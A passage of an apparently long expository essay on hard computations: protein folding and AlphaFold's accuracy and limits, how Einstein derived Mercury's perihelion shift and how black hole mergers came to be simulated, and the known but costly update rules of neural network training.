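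Anfinsen concluded that a protein in its normal surroundings settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which combines the energy of a shape with the number of ways the atoms can arrange themselves in it. Exceptions include chains that need helper proteins to keep them from clumping together and chains that fold only around a partner molecule.

### Levinthal's estimate

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find this shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 residues can take three positions, the chain has $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, possible shapes. At ten trillion tries a second, trying them all would take about $10^{27}$ years, while the universe is about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years old. Levinthal's own estimate was higher, at $10^{300}$ shapes, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

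Real proteins escape this because they don't search blindly. Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed in 1992 how little guidance a chain needs. In their model each residue has one right position and two wrong ones, and a wrong position has an extra energy $U$. A wrong residue turns right at a rate $k$, and a right one turns wrong at a rate $Kk$, where $K=2e^{-U/k_BT}$ and $k_BT$ is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. All $N$ residues are right for a fraction $(1+K)^{-N}$ of the time, and each such spell lasts $1/(NKk)$ on average. The average wait for one is therefore about

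$$\tau\approx\frac{(1+K)^N}{NKk}$$

At a billion changes a second, a chain of 100 residues would take about $10^{29}$ years to fold with no energy difference. If the energy difference $U$ is twice the thermal energy, the time falls to about a second, and at three times the thermal energy, to about a microsecond. Folding is faster because residues that reach the right position tend to stay there.

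The model leaves out the interactions between distant parts of the chain, which hold real proteins together. Biophysicists describe the full problem as motion on an energy landscape shaped roughly like a funnel, with the folded state at the bottom and many unfolded shapes around the rim. A chain with a random sequence would probably get stuck in one of many hollows on the way down, but evolution has favoured sequences with few deep hollows.

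Folding can be very fast on such a landscape. Kubelka, Hofrichter and Eaton, in *The protein folding ‘speed limit’*, estimate that a chain of $N$ residues needs at least roughly $N/100$ microseconds to fold. *Methionine in a protein hydrophobic core drives tight interactions* describes a 137-residue piece of spider-silk protein, for which the limit is about 1.4 microseconds. The natural version folds in around 100 microseconds, and a modified version in 1.9 ± 0.8 microseconds.

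### Why hardness proofs don't stop proteins

Computer scientists have proved that folding is hard even in very simple models. In the HP model, the residues sit on the points of a grid and come in two kinds, hydrophobic (water-avoiding) and polar. The energy falls by one unit for each pair of hydrophobic residues that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, showed that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-complete even on a two-dimensional grid. Similar proofs exist for three dimensions. Hydrophobic residues tend to gather into a large block, and the hard part is finding the best arrangement for the few irregularities inside it.

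These theorems cover every possible sequence, including ones designed to be difficult, much like the theorem about density functionals. A living organism needs only sequences that fold. If a mutation produced one of the difficult sequences, the protein would not fold reliably, and natural selection would tend to remove it. A protein also doesn't have to reach its lowest-energy shape to work. PAI-1, which helps to regulate blood clots, works in a shape that it loses within hours as it changes into a more stable, inactive one. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, an early hardness proof, claimed to apply only to algorithms and left open how their difficulty relates to what molecules do.

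### Molecular dynamics

The governing equation for a protein is the Schrödinger equation, but the cost of quantum chemistry rules out solving it accurately for thousands of atoms at every moment of folding. Molecular dynamics treats each atom as a point that obeys Newton's second law. The forces come from a force field, a formula that gives the energy for any positions of the atoms. A typical one is

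$$E=\sum_{\text{bonds}}k_b(b-b_0)^2+\sum_{\text{angles}}k_\theta(\theta-\theta_0)^2+\sum_{\text{twists}}k_\phi\,[1+\cos(n\phi-\delta)]+\sum_{i<j}\left[\frac{A_{ij}}{r_{ij}^{12}}-\frac{B_{ij}}{r_{ij}^{6}}+\frac{q_iq_j}{r_{ij}}\right]$$

The first two sums treat bonds and the angles between them as springs with natural lengths $b_0$ and angles $\theta_0$. The third gives the energy of twisting the chain around a bond. The last covers pairs of atoms that are not directly bonded and are a distance $r_{ij}$ apart. These atoms repel each other at very short range, attract each other weakly a little further out, and exert electric forces according to their charges $q$.

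A force field is an approximation to quantum mechanics, so a folding simulation that uses one is not a first-principles calculation. It leaves out the electrons and includes their effects only through constants, which chemists fit to quantum calculations on small molecules and to measurements. In standard force fields, the charges stay fixed when the surroundings change, and bonds can't break.

Small errors in the constants can be serious because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, often by 5 to 15 kcal/mol. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* warns that even minor errors could make a shape other than the true one the most stable in the simulation. If a protein of 100 residues is stable by 10 kcal/mol, an error of 0.1 kcal/mol per residue, a tenth of chemical accuracy, is enough to cancel that stability if the errors all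 favor the unfolded state.

Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate with a period of about 10 femtoseconds ($10^{-14}$ seconds), so the time step has to be shorter than that. The simulations in *FF12MC* used steps of 1 femtosecond. At that step size, simulating one millisecond takes $10^{12}$ steps, and at each one the computer must calculate the forces on every atom of the protein and the water around it. If each step took a thousandth of a second to compute, the run would last 32 years. Each step starts from the result of the last, so extra processors can share the work within a step but can't compute later steps in advance.

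D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer called Anton, with chips designed specifically for molecular dynamics simulation. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) used it to simulate 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 residues, all with the same force field. Each simulation covered between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond. They kept each protein close to its melting temperature, so that it folded and unfolded repeatedly, and saw more than 400 folding and unfolding events in a total of about 8 milliseconds of simulated time.

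Eleven of the 12 proteins folded on their own into the shape known from experiments. The twelfth was unstable in its folded state in the simulation, so the team replaced it with a related protein that has the same overall structure. For eight of the final 12, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms (Å) of the measured one, averaged over the chain. The three with the largest deviations were all bundles of three helices, which the team took as a hint of a small remaining error in the force field.

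The simulations also showed how the proteins fold, which experiments can hardly observe directly. The overall layout of the chain and some of its helices and sheets appeared early, and most contacts between distant residues formed later. Of the 11 proteins large enough to analyse this way, nine followed essentially one route and two could follow either of two. These results are good evidence that the force field describes small proteins well, but the team had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast. Many ordinary proteins have several hundred residues and take milliseconds or longer to fold, so simulating them would take far more computing, and errors in the force field could accumulate further.

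### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

According to *Starting at Go*, by around 2010 researchers had begun to turn from purely physical methods to statistical ones based on evolution. If residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, for example, a mutation that makes residue 20 bulkier may cause the protein to lose its shape unless residue 75 becomes smaller. Over many generations, the two positions tend to change together. Researchers can line up the versions of a protein found in thousands of species, look for such pairs, and infer which residues are in contact.

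Simple correlations are misleading, because if residue 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 110, then 20 and 110 will also be correlated. Direct coupling analysis handles this by fitting a probability to the whole sequence:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_N)\propto\exp\left[\sum_i h_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, $h_i$ reflects how common each amino acid is at that position, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between positions $i$ and $j$. Large values of $J_{ij}$ suggest that the two positions are in contact.

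AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, is a neural network that learns to extract this kind of information for itself. Its main input is the protein's sequence together with related sequences from databases that hold billions of them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two tables inside the network, one with a row for each related sequence and one with an entry for each pair of residues. The network uses each table to update the other, 48 times. Some updates work on triangles of residues, because if A is near B and B is near C, A and C can't be far apart. A final part of the network turns the result into positions for all the atoms except hydrogen, and the network then feeds its output back in to refine it.

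The network learned from protein structures that experimenters had already measured. DeepMind put their number at about 170,000, collected over five decades in the public Protein Data Bank. The published version used only structures released by April 2018, which left later ones for testing. Training took about 11 days on 128 specialized processor cores, and predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute on one graphics processor. A conventional force field is used only at the end, to correct unrealistic bond lengths and overlaps, and Jumper and colleagues found that it did not improve the accuracy of the overall shape.

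In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. On CASP's scale of 0 to 100, where about 90 counts as competitive with experiment, its median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest targets. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to judge the contest, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were practically indistinguishable from the measured structures. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close relative in the training data, its median error was 1.46 Å. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

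Jumper had previously worked on the physical approach as a co-author of *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010), which reported earlier long simulations on Anton.

### Complexes and moving shapes

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in stages, and it relies less on related sequences. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules within 2 Å of their measured position in 80.5 per cent of cases, and in 93.2 per cent when given the location of the binding site. A conventional docking program, which scores positions with physics-based formulas, succeeds in about 60 per cent of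 cases when given the same information.

The developers of newer systems report further gains. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company in the same group as DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of unfamiliar complexes. In May the research institute Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

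A single predicted shape doesn't fully describe many proteins, because some switch between shapes as they work and others never settle into one. BioEmu, published by Microsoft researchers in 2025, generates thousands of alternative shapes per hour on one graphics processor, in proportion to how often the protein should adopt them. It predicts the free-energy difference between folded and unfolded states with an error of around 1 kcal/mol. BioEmu makes new simulations unnecessary for some questions because it was trained on a large stock of existing ones. Its training data combined more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as in the 2011 Anton study, with predicted AlphaFold structures and measurements of protein stability.

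### Did AlphaFold solve protein folding?

CASP's organizers recognized AlphaFold 2 as a solution to the problem of predicting a protein's shape. People who emphasize this result take it to show that a calculation can look hopeless simply because everyone has the wrong method in mind. Biologists had expected to need either vast simulations or years of laboratory work for each protein. A network trained in less than two weeks now predicts the shape of most proteins in minutes, without tracking atoms as the protein folds. Levinthal's number and the trillion steps per millisecond measure how much work particular methods would require.

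The opposing view is that researchers had already done most of the work through experiments. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that repeating the experiments behind the Protein Data Bank would cost about 19 billion dollars, roughly 100,000 dollars per structure, and judges that AlphaFold would have been impossible without those experiments. More than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed data to the archive, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. AlphaFold in effect extends their past results to similar cases. Its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. The proteins it predicts poorly include those without known relatives and highly variable ones such as antibodies, according to *A practical guide to FAIR data management*.

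In *Machine learning meets physics*, the physicists Levine and Tu recall a seminar in the late 1980s at which Terry Sejnowski presented neural networks for predicting parts of protein structure. The results were mediocre, and many in the audience wondered why anyone would choose neural networks over traditional methods. Levine and Tu attribute the networks' later success to much faster computers, better network designs, far more data, and three decades of theory. The Protein Data Bank grew from about 1,000 structures in 1990 to more than 200,000 in 2024. Levine and Tu can't say how far the field would have got without the theory, but they note that theorists came up with the idea of using correlated evolution.

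Levine and Tu also distinguish predicting protein structures from understanding how proteins fold, and AlphaFold has contributed much less to the second. It predicts a protein's final shape but not the route the chain takes, how fast it folds or the energy barriers it crosses. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network, one for each stage of its calculation, and these improve smoothly towards the final shape. But they are successive guesses, and nothing in the training required them to match the stages a real chain passes through as it folds. Researchers who want to know the route still need simulations or very fast experiments.

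### Tests with altered proteins

If the networks had learned the physics of folding, their predictions should change when mutations disrupt the chemistry that holds a protein together. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested this on 200 proteins. They replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the residues, mostly near the middle of the chain, with unsuitable ones, such as large polar residues in place of small hydrophobic ones. They measured how closely AlphaFold 3's new prediction matched its original one, on a scale where 0.5 or more means the same overall fold.

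With 40 per cent of the residues replaced, single-chain proteins still kept their fold on average in AlphaFold 3's predictions. With 20 per cent replaced, the model's average confidence score was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction. The tests also included 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch folds when certain residues change. AlphaFold 3's predictions showed little sign of the switch, even when the mutations targeted those residues.

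Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorized structures. But its predictions were just as insensitive for proteins without close relatives in the training data, which simple copying doesn't explain well. Another likely cause is the list of related sequences it uses, because a search with a damaged sequence can still find relatives of the original, which still indicate the old fold. The predictions of the first version of ESMFold, which doesn't use such a list, changed much more. In one protein with 40 per cent of its residues replaced, the similarity to the original prediction was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. The study didn't compare any of the altered predictions with experiments, so it doesn't show which network was more accurate. Some insensitivity is correct, since natural proteins that share only a third of their residues often have the same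 fold. However, natural selection has filtered the differences between those proteins, while Feldman and colleagues chose changes that were meant to be damaging.

Tests on binding partners gave similar results. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) replaced every residue in an enzyme's binding site for ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed the positive charges that had held the negatively charged ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks all still put ATP in the same position. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky residues instead, some networks still put ATP there, with atoms overlapping. Across 285 complexes, more than half of the positions that AlphaFold 3 had predicted correctly stayed the same after the researchers destroyed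 the binding site.

The test is somewhat unfair, because the network has to place the molecule somewhere, and low confidence is the only way its output can indicate that the molecule doesn't bind. The networks also responded to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added chemical groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. A model can be useful in the laboratory without having learned the physics. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites studies in which researchers searching for new binding molecules did about as well with AlphaFold 2's predictions as with measured structures.

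The best evidence that such networks have learned something general comes from protein design. Biohub hypothesizes that a language model trained on sequences from all of life will learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Some of the designs bound tightly in laboratory tests, and Biohub says that they had little similarity to anything in public databases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also reports evidence of binding for designs from a general-purpose model, although predicting a complete structure remained a weak point. The network's errors matter less in design than in predicting the effect of a mutation, because a designer can choose sequences that the network handles well and discard the ones that fail in the laboratory, while a doctor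 studying a patient's mutation cannot choose the sequence.

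## General relativity

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is the usual example of a theory developed ahead of experiment. Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915 with very little new data, then used it to calculate a feature of Mercury's orbit by hand. He had to find the law first, whereas chemists, lattice physicists, engineers and biologists already had their laws and struggled to work out the consequences.

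### A law found from a few requirements

Several requirements narrowed Einstein's search for a law of gravity. All objects fall at the same rate, whatever their mass or material, which suggested to him that gravity is a property of space and time. The law also had to keep the same form in any coordinate system, conserve energy and momentum, and agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and motion is slow.

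These requirements leave very little freedom. In the early 1970s David Lovelock proved that, if the law contains no derivatives of the geometry beyond the second, only one form is possible in four dimensions:

$$R_{\alpha\beta}-\tfrac12 R\,g_{\alpha\beta}+\Lambda g_{\alpha\beta}=\frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\alpha\beta}$$

The metric, $g_{\alpha\beta}$, converts small differences in coordinates into distances and times. $R_{\alpha\beta}$ and $R$ measure the curvature of spacetime and depend on the metric and its first and second derivatives. $T_{\alpha\beta}$ is the density and flow of energy and momentum. Matter and energy curve spacetime, and an object acted on only by gravity follows the straightest possible path through it. The indices cover time and the three directions of space, so the equation represents ten equations with ten unknown functions.

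The gravitational constant $G$ comes from Newton's law and $\Lambda$ from astronomical measurements, since reasoning alone does not give either constant. $\Lambda$ is too small to matter for planets or black holes. Sperhake (2014) points out in *The numerical relativity breakthrough for binary black holes* that gravity itself carries energy and therefore produces more gravity. Gluons act on each other in a similar way, and this makes the equations of both theories nonlinear.

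In 1913, before he found the final equations, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a different law, which Einstein defended for more than two years. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe a manuscript in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested this law on Mercury's orbit. They first got an effect of 1,821 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), because they had used a solar mass ten times too large, and the formula squares that mass. The corrected value was 18, but astronomers had about 45 to explain. Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued working on the theory.

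In November 1915, Einstein listed among his reasons for abandoning his 1913 theory that it predicted an advance of only 18 arcseconds per century in Mercury's perihelion. Late in life he wrote that the final equations would be convincing even if none of the classic observations had supported them. That may be true, but his reasoning in 1913 had also convinced him of the earlier theory, which was wrong.

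### Mercury's orbit by hand

In Newton's theory, a planet alone with the Sun repeats the same ellipse forever. In Einstein's, the ellipse slowly turns, so the planet's closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward a little on each orbit. Einstein started from flat spacetime and added the Sun's effect as a small correction. If $r$ is the distance from the Sun, $x=1/r$ and $\varphi$ is the planet's angle, the orbit obeys

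$$\frac{d^2x}{d\varphi^2}=\frac{\alpha}{2B^2}-x+\frac{3}{2}\,\alpha x^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, and the angular momentum of the orbit determines $B$. Only the last term is new. For the Sun, $\alpha$ is 2.95 km, and Mercury is on average about 58 million km away, so the new term is only about $8\times10^{-8}$ times as large as the one before it. Einstein could therefore keep its first effect on the orbit and ignore the rest. The perihelion advances on each orbit by

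$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

where $a$ is half the length of the ellipse and $e$ measures how elongated it is. For Mercury, $a$ is 57.91 million km and $e$ is 0.2056, and $GM/c^2$ for the Sun is 1.477 km:

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi\times1.477}{57.91\times10^6\times0.9577}=5.02\times10^{-7}\ \text{radians}=0.1035\ \text{arcseconds}$$

General relativity predicts that Mercury's perihelion advances by 43 arcseconds per century, the total over 415.2 orbits. Astronomers had found an advance of 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century that the pull of the other planets did not explain.

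The calculation was easy because gravity near Mercury is weak and one body dominates. Mercury has about a six-millionth of the Sun's mass, so Einstein could ignore its effect on the geometry. He could also expand in a small parameter, and the next term would change the answer by only about one part in ten million. The mathematician David Hilbert congratulated him on how fast he could calculate, unaware that Einstein had practised on the 1913 law. Einstein presented the result on 18 November 1915, a week before the final field equations. He used an earlier version that agrees with them in empty space, which is all Mercury's orbit requires.

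### Schwarzschild's exact solution

Einstein had not expected a simple exact solution. The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild sent him one about a month later, while serving in the German army. Schwarzschild (1916), in *On the Gravitational Field of a Mass Point according to Einstein's Theory*, considered a single mass that never changes and looks the same from every direction. With this much symmetry, the ten unknown functions of four coordinates reduce to three functions of one variable, and he could solve their equations one after another. The result is

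$$ds^2=\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{R}\right)c^2dt^2-\frac{dR^2}{1-\alpha/R}-R^2\left(d\theta^2+\sin^2\theta\,d\phi^2\right)$$

Here $ds$ is the separation in spacetime between two neighbouring events, $t$ is time, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are angles like latitude and longitude, and $2\pi R$ is the circumference of a circle around the mass. For Mercury, the difference between Schwarzschild's solution and Einstein's approximation was far too small to measure. But Schwarzschild also showed that no other solution meets these conditions, which would have been very difficult to prove by approximation.

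If all the mass lies inside $R=\alpha$, nothing can escape from within that radius, not even light. This boundary is the event horizon of a black hole, which physicists took decades to understand. A rotating black hole has less symmetry, and Roy Kerr found its exact solution only in 1963. According to *The Era of Precision in Computational Models of Gravitational Waves* (Sperhake, 2026), all known exact solutions rely on major assumptions about symmetry.

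### Two black holes

General relativity is intractable even for two bodies, whereas Newtonian gravity becomes intractable only with three. Two orbiting black holes lose energy by emitting gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. They spiral inwards and merge, and the new black hole vibrates briefly before it settles down. Outside matter plays no part, so with $\Lambda$ neglected the governing equation is just $R_{\alpha\beta}=0$. *New frontiers in Numerical Relativity* (2013) notes that no closed-form solution to this problem is known.

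The value of $GM/(rc^2)$, where $M$ is the total mass and $r$ the distance between the two bodies, gives a rough idea of when an expansion will work:

| System | $GM/(rc^2)$ | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury and the Sun | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ | One correction to Newton, by hand |
| Two black holes of 30 solar masses each, 10,000 km apart | 0.009 | Several corrections to Newton |
| The same pair, 1,000 km apart | 0.09 | Simulation takes over around here |
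| The same pair, about 180 km apart and starting to merge | 0.5 | Simulation |

At 0.5, higher powers shrink too slowly for the first few terms to be enough, as they do for the strong force at low energies. After the merger, physicists can use an expansion again because the new black hole is close to Kerr's solution. They need full simulations only for roughly the last ten orbits and the merger.

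### Forty years of crashing codes

A simulation needs a starting state and a rule for computing the next moment, but Einstein's equations treat space and time together. In the early 1960s, Richard Arnowitt, Stanley Deser and Charles Misner separated them by dividing spacetime into slices, each containing all of space at one time. In this ADM formulation, six of the ten equations give the change from one slice to the next, and the other four are constraints that every slice must satisfy.

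In 1964 Susan Hahn and Richard Lindquist made the first known attempt at a simulation, in which two black holes start at rest and fall straight towards each other. Their computer completed only a few dozen time steps. The holes seemed to move apart because Hahn and Lindquist had measured the distance between them in coordinates, which need not correspond to real distances. In the 1970s Andrej Čadež, Larry Smarr and Kenneth Eppley tried again on computers about 300 times faster, but numerical errors still ended their runs early.

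Smarr and James York found one cause in 1978 by studying a single black hole, for which they knew the exact solution. With the simplest choice of time coordinate, part of the grid falls into the singularity, the point of infinite curvature at the centre, after a time of $\pi GM/c^3$. This is about half a millisecond for a black hole of 30 solar masses, while two such holes 1,000 km apart take about 70 milliseconds to complete one orbit. Smarr and York kept the grid out of the singularity by choosing a time coordinate that advances more slowly near it.

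According to *Probing Strong Field Gravity Through Numerical Simulations* (2015), until the mid-1990s most researchers thought the main remaining obstacle was a lack of computing power. In 1993 more than 40 researchers at ten American institutions began a joint effort, the Binary Black Hole Grand Challenge, with far better computers. They completed simulations of head-on collisions, but longer simulations kept crashing however they changed the coordinates or the algorithms.

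A more basic problem was that the ADM equations are in general not well posed. Equations are well posed if they have a unique solution and a small enough change in the starting state always makes only a small change in the result. Chaotic systems can pass this test, because their errors grow at a limited rate. A simple pair of equations shows how a system can fail it:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial v}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}$$

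Suppose that $u$ and $v$ should both be zero, but rounding gives $v$ a small ripple, $\varepsilon\sin kx$. The exact solution is then $u=\varepsilon kt\cos k(x+t)$. The error in $u$ is proportional to $k$, which is larger for finer ripples. A grid with half the spacing can represent ripples twice as fine, so the error can grow twice as fast. In more complicated systems of this type, the growth can be exponential, at a rate that also rises with $k$. Using more computing power to refine the grid can therefore make the problem worse.

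The remedy was to rewrite the equations. In 1952 Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat had proved that Einstein's equations are well posed if each coordinate obeys a wave equation. In empty space they then take the form

$$g^{\gamma\delta}\,\partial_\gamma\partial_\delta\,g_{\alpha\beta}+(\text{terms with at most first derivatives})=0$$

which is a wave equation for each part of the metric. Frans Pretorius used a generalized version that allows other coordinates. Following a suggestion by Carsten Gundlach, he also added multiples of the constraints to the equations. The constraints equal zero in any true solution, so the extra terms leave true solutions unchanged, but they make numerical violations of the constraints die away. He also cut the region around each singularity out of the grid, since nothing inside a horizon can affect the outside.

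In *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes* (2005), Pretorius reported the first simulation of two black holes that orbit each other, merge and settle into a single black hole. The two completed about one orbit and emitted roughly 5 per cent of their mass as gravitational waves. The runs took from a few days to several months on 128 computer nodes. He listed eight features of his code and wrote that "some or all" of them might explain its stability.

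About six months later, groups at the University of Texas at Brownsville and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center succeeded with a different method, and their results agreed closely with his. They used a modified version of the ADM equations that had proved more stable in practice before mathematicians confirmed that it was well posed. Faster computers were also necessary, because orbiting black holes require a three-dimensional grid, but the computers of the 1990s could not make up for ill-posed equations.

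### What a merger costs now

In *The SXS Collaboration's third catalog of binary black hole simulations*, Scheel, Boyle and colleagues (2025) estimate that 3,756 simulations took 480 million processor-core hours. The average is about 128,000 core-hours per simulation, or 53 days on a hundred cores, which usually includes two or three runs at different resolutions to check the error. Half of the simulations cover 22 orbits or more. Their code represents the geometry by sums of smooth functions, which they estimate is over 1,000 times more efficient than using values at grid points.

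Since Einstein's equations for empty space contain no fixed length, one simulation of a black hole pair can be rescaled to any total mass. For nearly circular orbits, seven parameters remain: the mass ratio and three components of each black hole's spin. Simulating every combination of ten values per parameter would take ten million simulations and more than a trillion core-hours. Physicists therefore build fast approximate models that interpolate between existing simulations.

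### Finding a law and deriving its consequences

In November 1915, Einstein found the law of general relativity by reasoning from a few requirements, which was extraordinary. He also used it to derive the precession of Mercury's orbit. That derivation took only a few pages because Mercury orbits in weak gravity. It took another 90 years before anyone could calculate from the same law how two orbiting black holes merge. Anyone who asks whether AI research could make a similar leap should specify whether they mean finding a law or calculating its consequences.

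Even for a black hole merger, some results are easy to derive. Stephen Hawking proved in 1971 that the total area of the horizons can never decrease. The area of a non-rotating black hole is proportional to the square of its mass, so two non-rotating holes of mass $m$ must leave one of mass at least $\sqrt2\,m$. They can therefore radiate at most $1-1/\sqrt2$, or 29 per cent, of their mass. Deriving this limit from Hawking's theorem takes a few lines of algebra, but finding the actual figure, about 5 per cent, required a simulation.

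Finding the right law can depend on being able to work out the consequences of each candidate. Einstein could compare his 1913 law with observation because its consequences for Mercury were easy to calculate. If the only evidence had come from merging black holes, no one at the time could have used it to tell this incorrect law from the correct one.

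## Neural network training: a known rule whose results are hard to foresee

Engineers write the governing equation of neural network training themselves, so nobody had to discover it. A full description of a training run has five parts: the network's architecture, the data, the loss, the distribution of the random starting parameters, and the update rule. For a small network, all five fit on half a page.

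### The complete system

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained a network to tell three species of iris apart from four measurements of each flower. The network turns the four numbers $x$ into ten intermediate numbers $h$, and these into three outputs $y$, one per species:

$$h=\varphi(W_1x+b_1),\qquad y=\varphi(W_2h+b_2),\qquad \varphi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

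The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ contain $40+30+10+3=83$ parameters. The training set has 120 flowers. The loss is $L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the output for the correct species of flower $i$, so it falls as the correct outputs approach 1. The computer draws each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets the biases to zero. It then repeatedly applies plain gradient descent, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$.

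A language model has the same five parts. Its architecture is usually a transformer, in which layers like those above alternate with "attention" layers that combine information from different positions in the text. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each step uses a fresh batch of text, and the update rule is usually a version of Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. If $g_t$ is the slope of the loss on the current batch for one parameter, Adam keeps two running averages:

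$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: $\hat m_t=m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, and likewise for $v$. A parameter whose slope is always 100 and one whose slope is always 0.01 both move by about $\eta$ per step. If the slope keeps changing sign, $m_t$ stays small and the parameter hardly moves. Typical settings are $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.95$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$.

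The computation for a full run is roughly

$$6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{training tokens}$$

For each token, the model's prediction takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the slopes takes about four more, for a total of about six. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By this rule, that takes $6\times(8\times10^9)\times10^{12}=4.8\times10^{22}$ operations. A chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need 3.8 years, and a thousand of them about 33 hours. As in molecular dynamics, extra chips can speed up only the work within each step.

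### Running the rule is the experiment

Physicists simulate a black hole merger because they can't stage one, and engineers simulate a wing because building it is expensive. Physical simulations have some error, for example from a grid that is too coarse or a force field with imperfect constants. A computer that runs the update rule exactly is carrying out the training run itself, so there is no modelling error. But a perfect simulation of the 8-billion-parameter run would take the same $4.8\times10^{22}$ operations as the run itself.

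Rounding is part of the rule that trains a network, whereas in a black hole simulation it is a departure from Einstein's equations. Coarser rounding therefore defines a different training rule, which produces a different network. Agrusa and colleagues compared several ways of training with 4-bit numbers, which need less computing, against the usual 16-bit training. The best method gave an 8-billion-parameter model a final loss less than 1.2 per cent higher than 16-bit training when the last 15 per cent of the layers stayed in 16 bits. When every layer used 4 bits, the same method worked for 300 billion tokens before the loss diverged.

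Short runs would not have revealed the best method either. On a second model, with 30 billion parameters, the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first. Training a smaller network or stopping early saves computation, but it is an experiment on a different system, so applying its result to the full run requires some law that connects the two.

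### Data at every step

Most of the physical cases start from a short list of conditions. A chemist needs a list of nuclei and the number of electrons, and seven numbers specify a black hole pair on a nearly circular orbit. Neither calculation requires further input. In training, the slope $g_t$ depends on the current batch, so new information enters at every step. The nearest physical counterpart would be the outside force $\mathbf{f}$ in the Navier-Stokes equations, if it were chosen anew at each moment from a stored collection.

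With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, recording each token of training text takes 17.6 bits, so a trillion tokens take 2.2 terabytes. A good language model can compress the text to perhaps 3 bits per token, which still leaves almost 400 gigabytes. No formula generates the same text, and a theory of training has to specify which of the text's properties matter.

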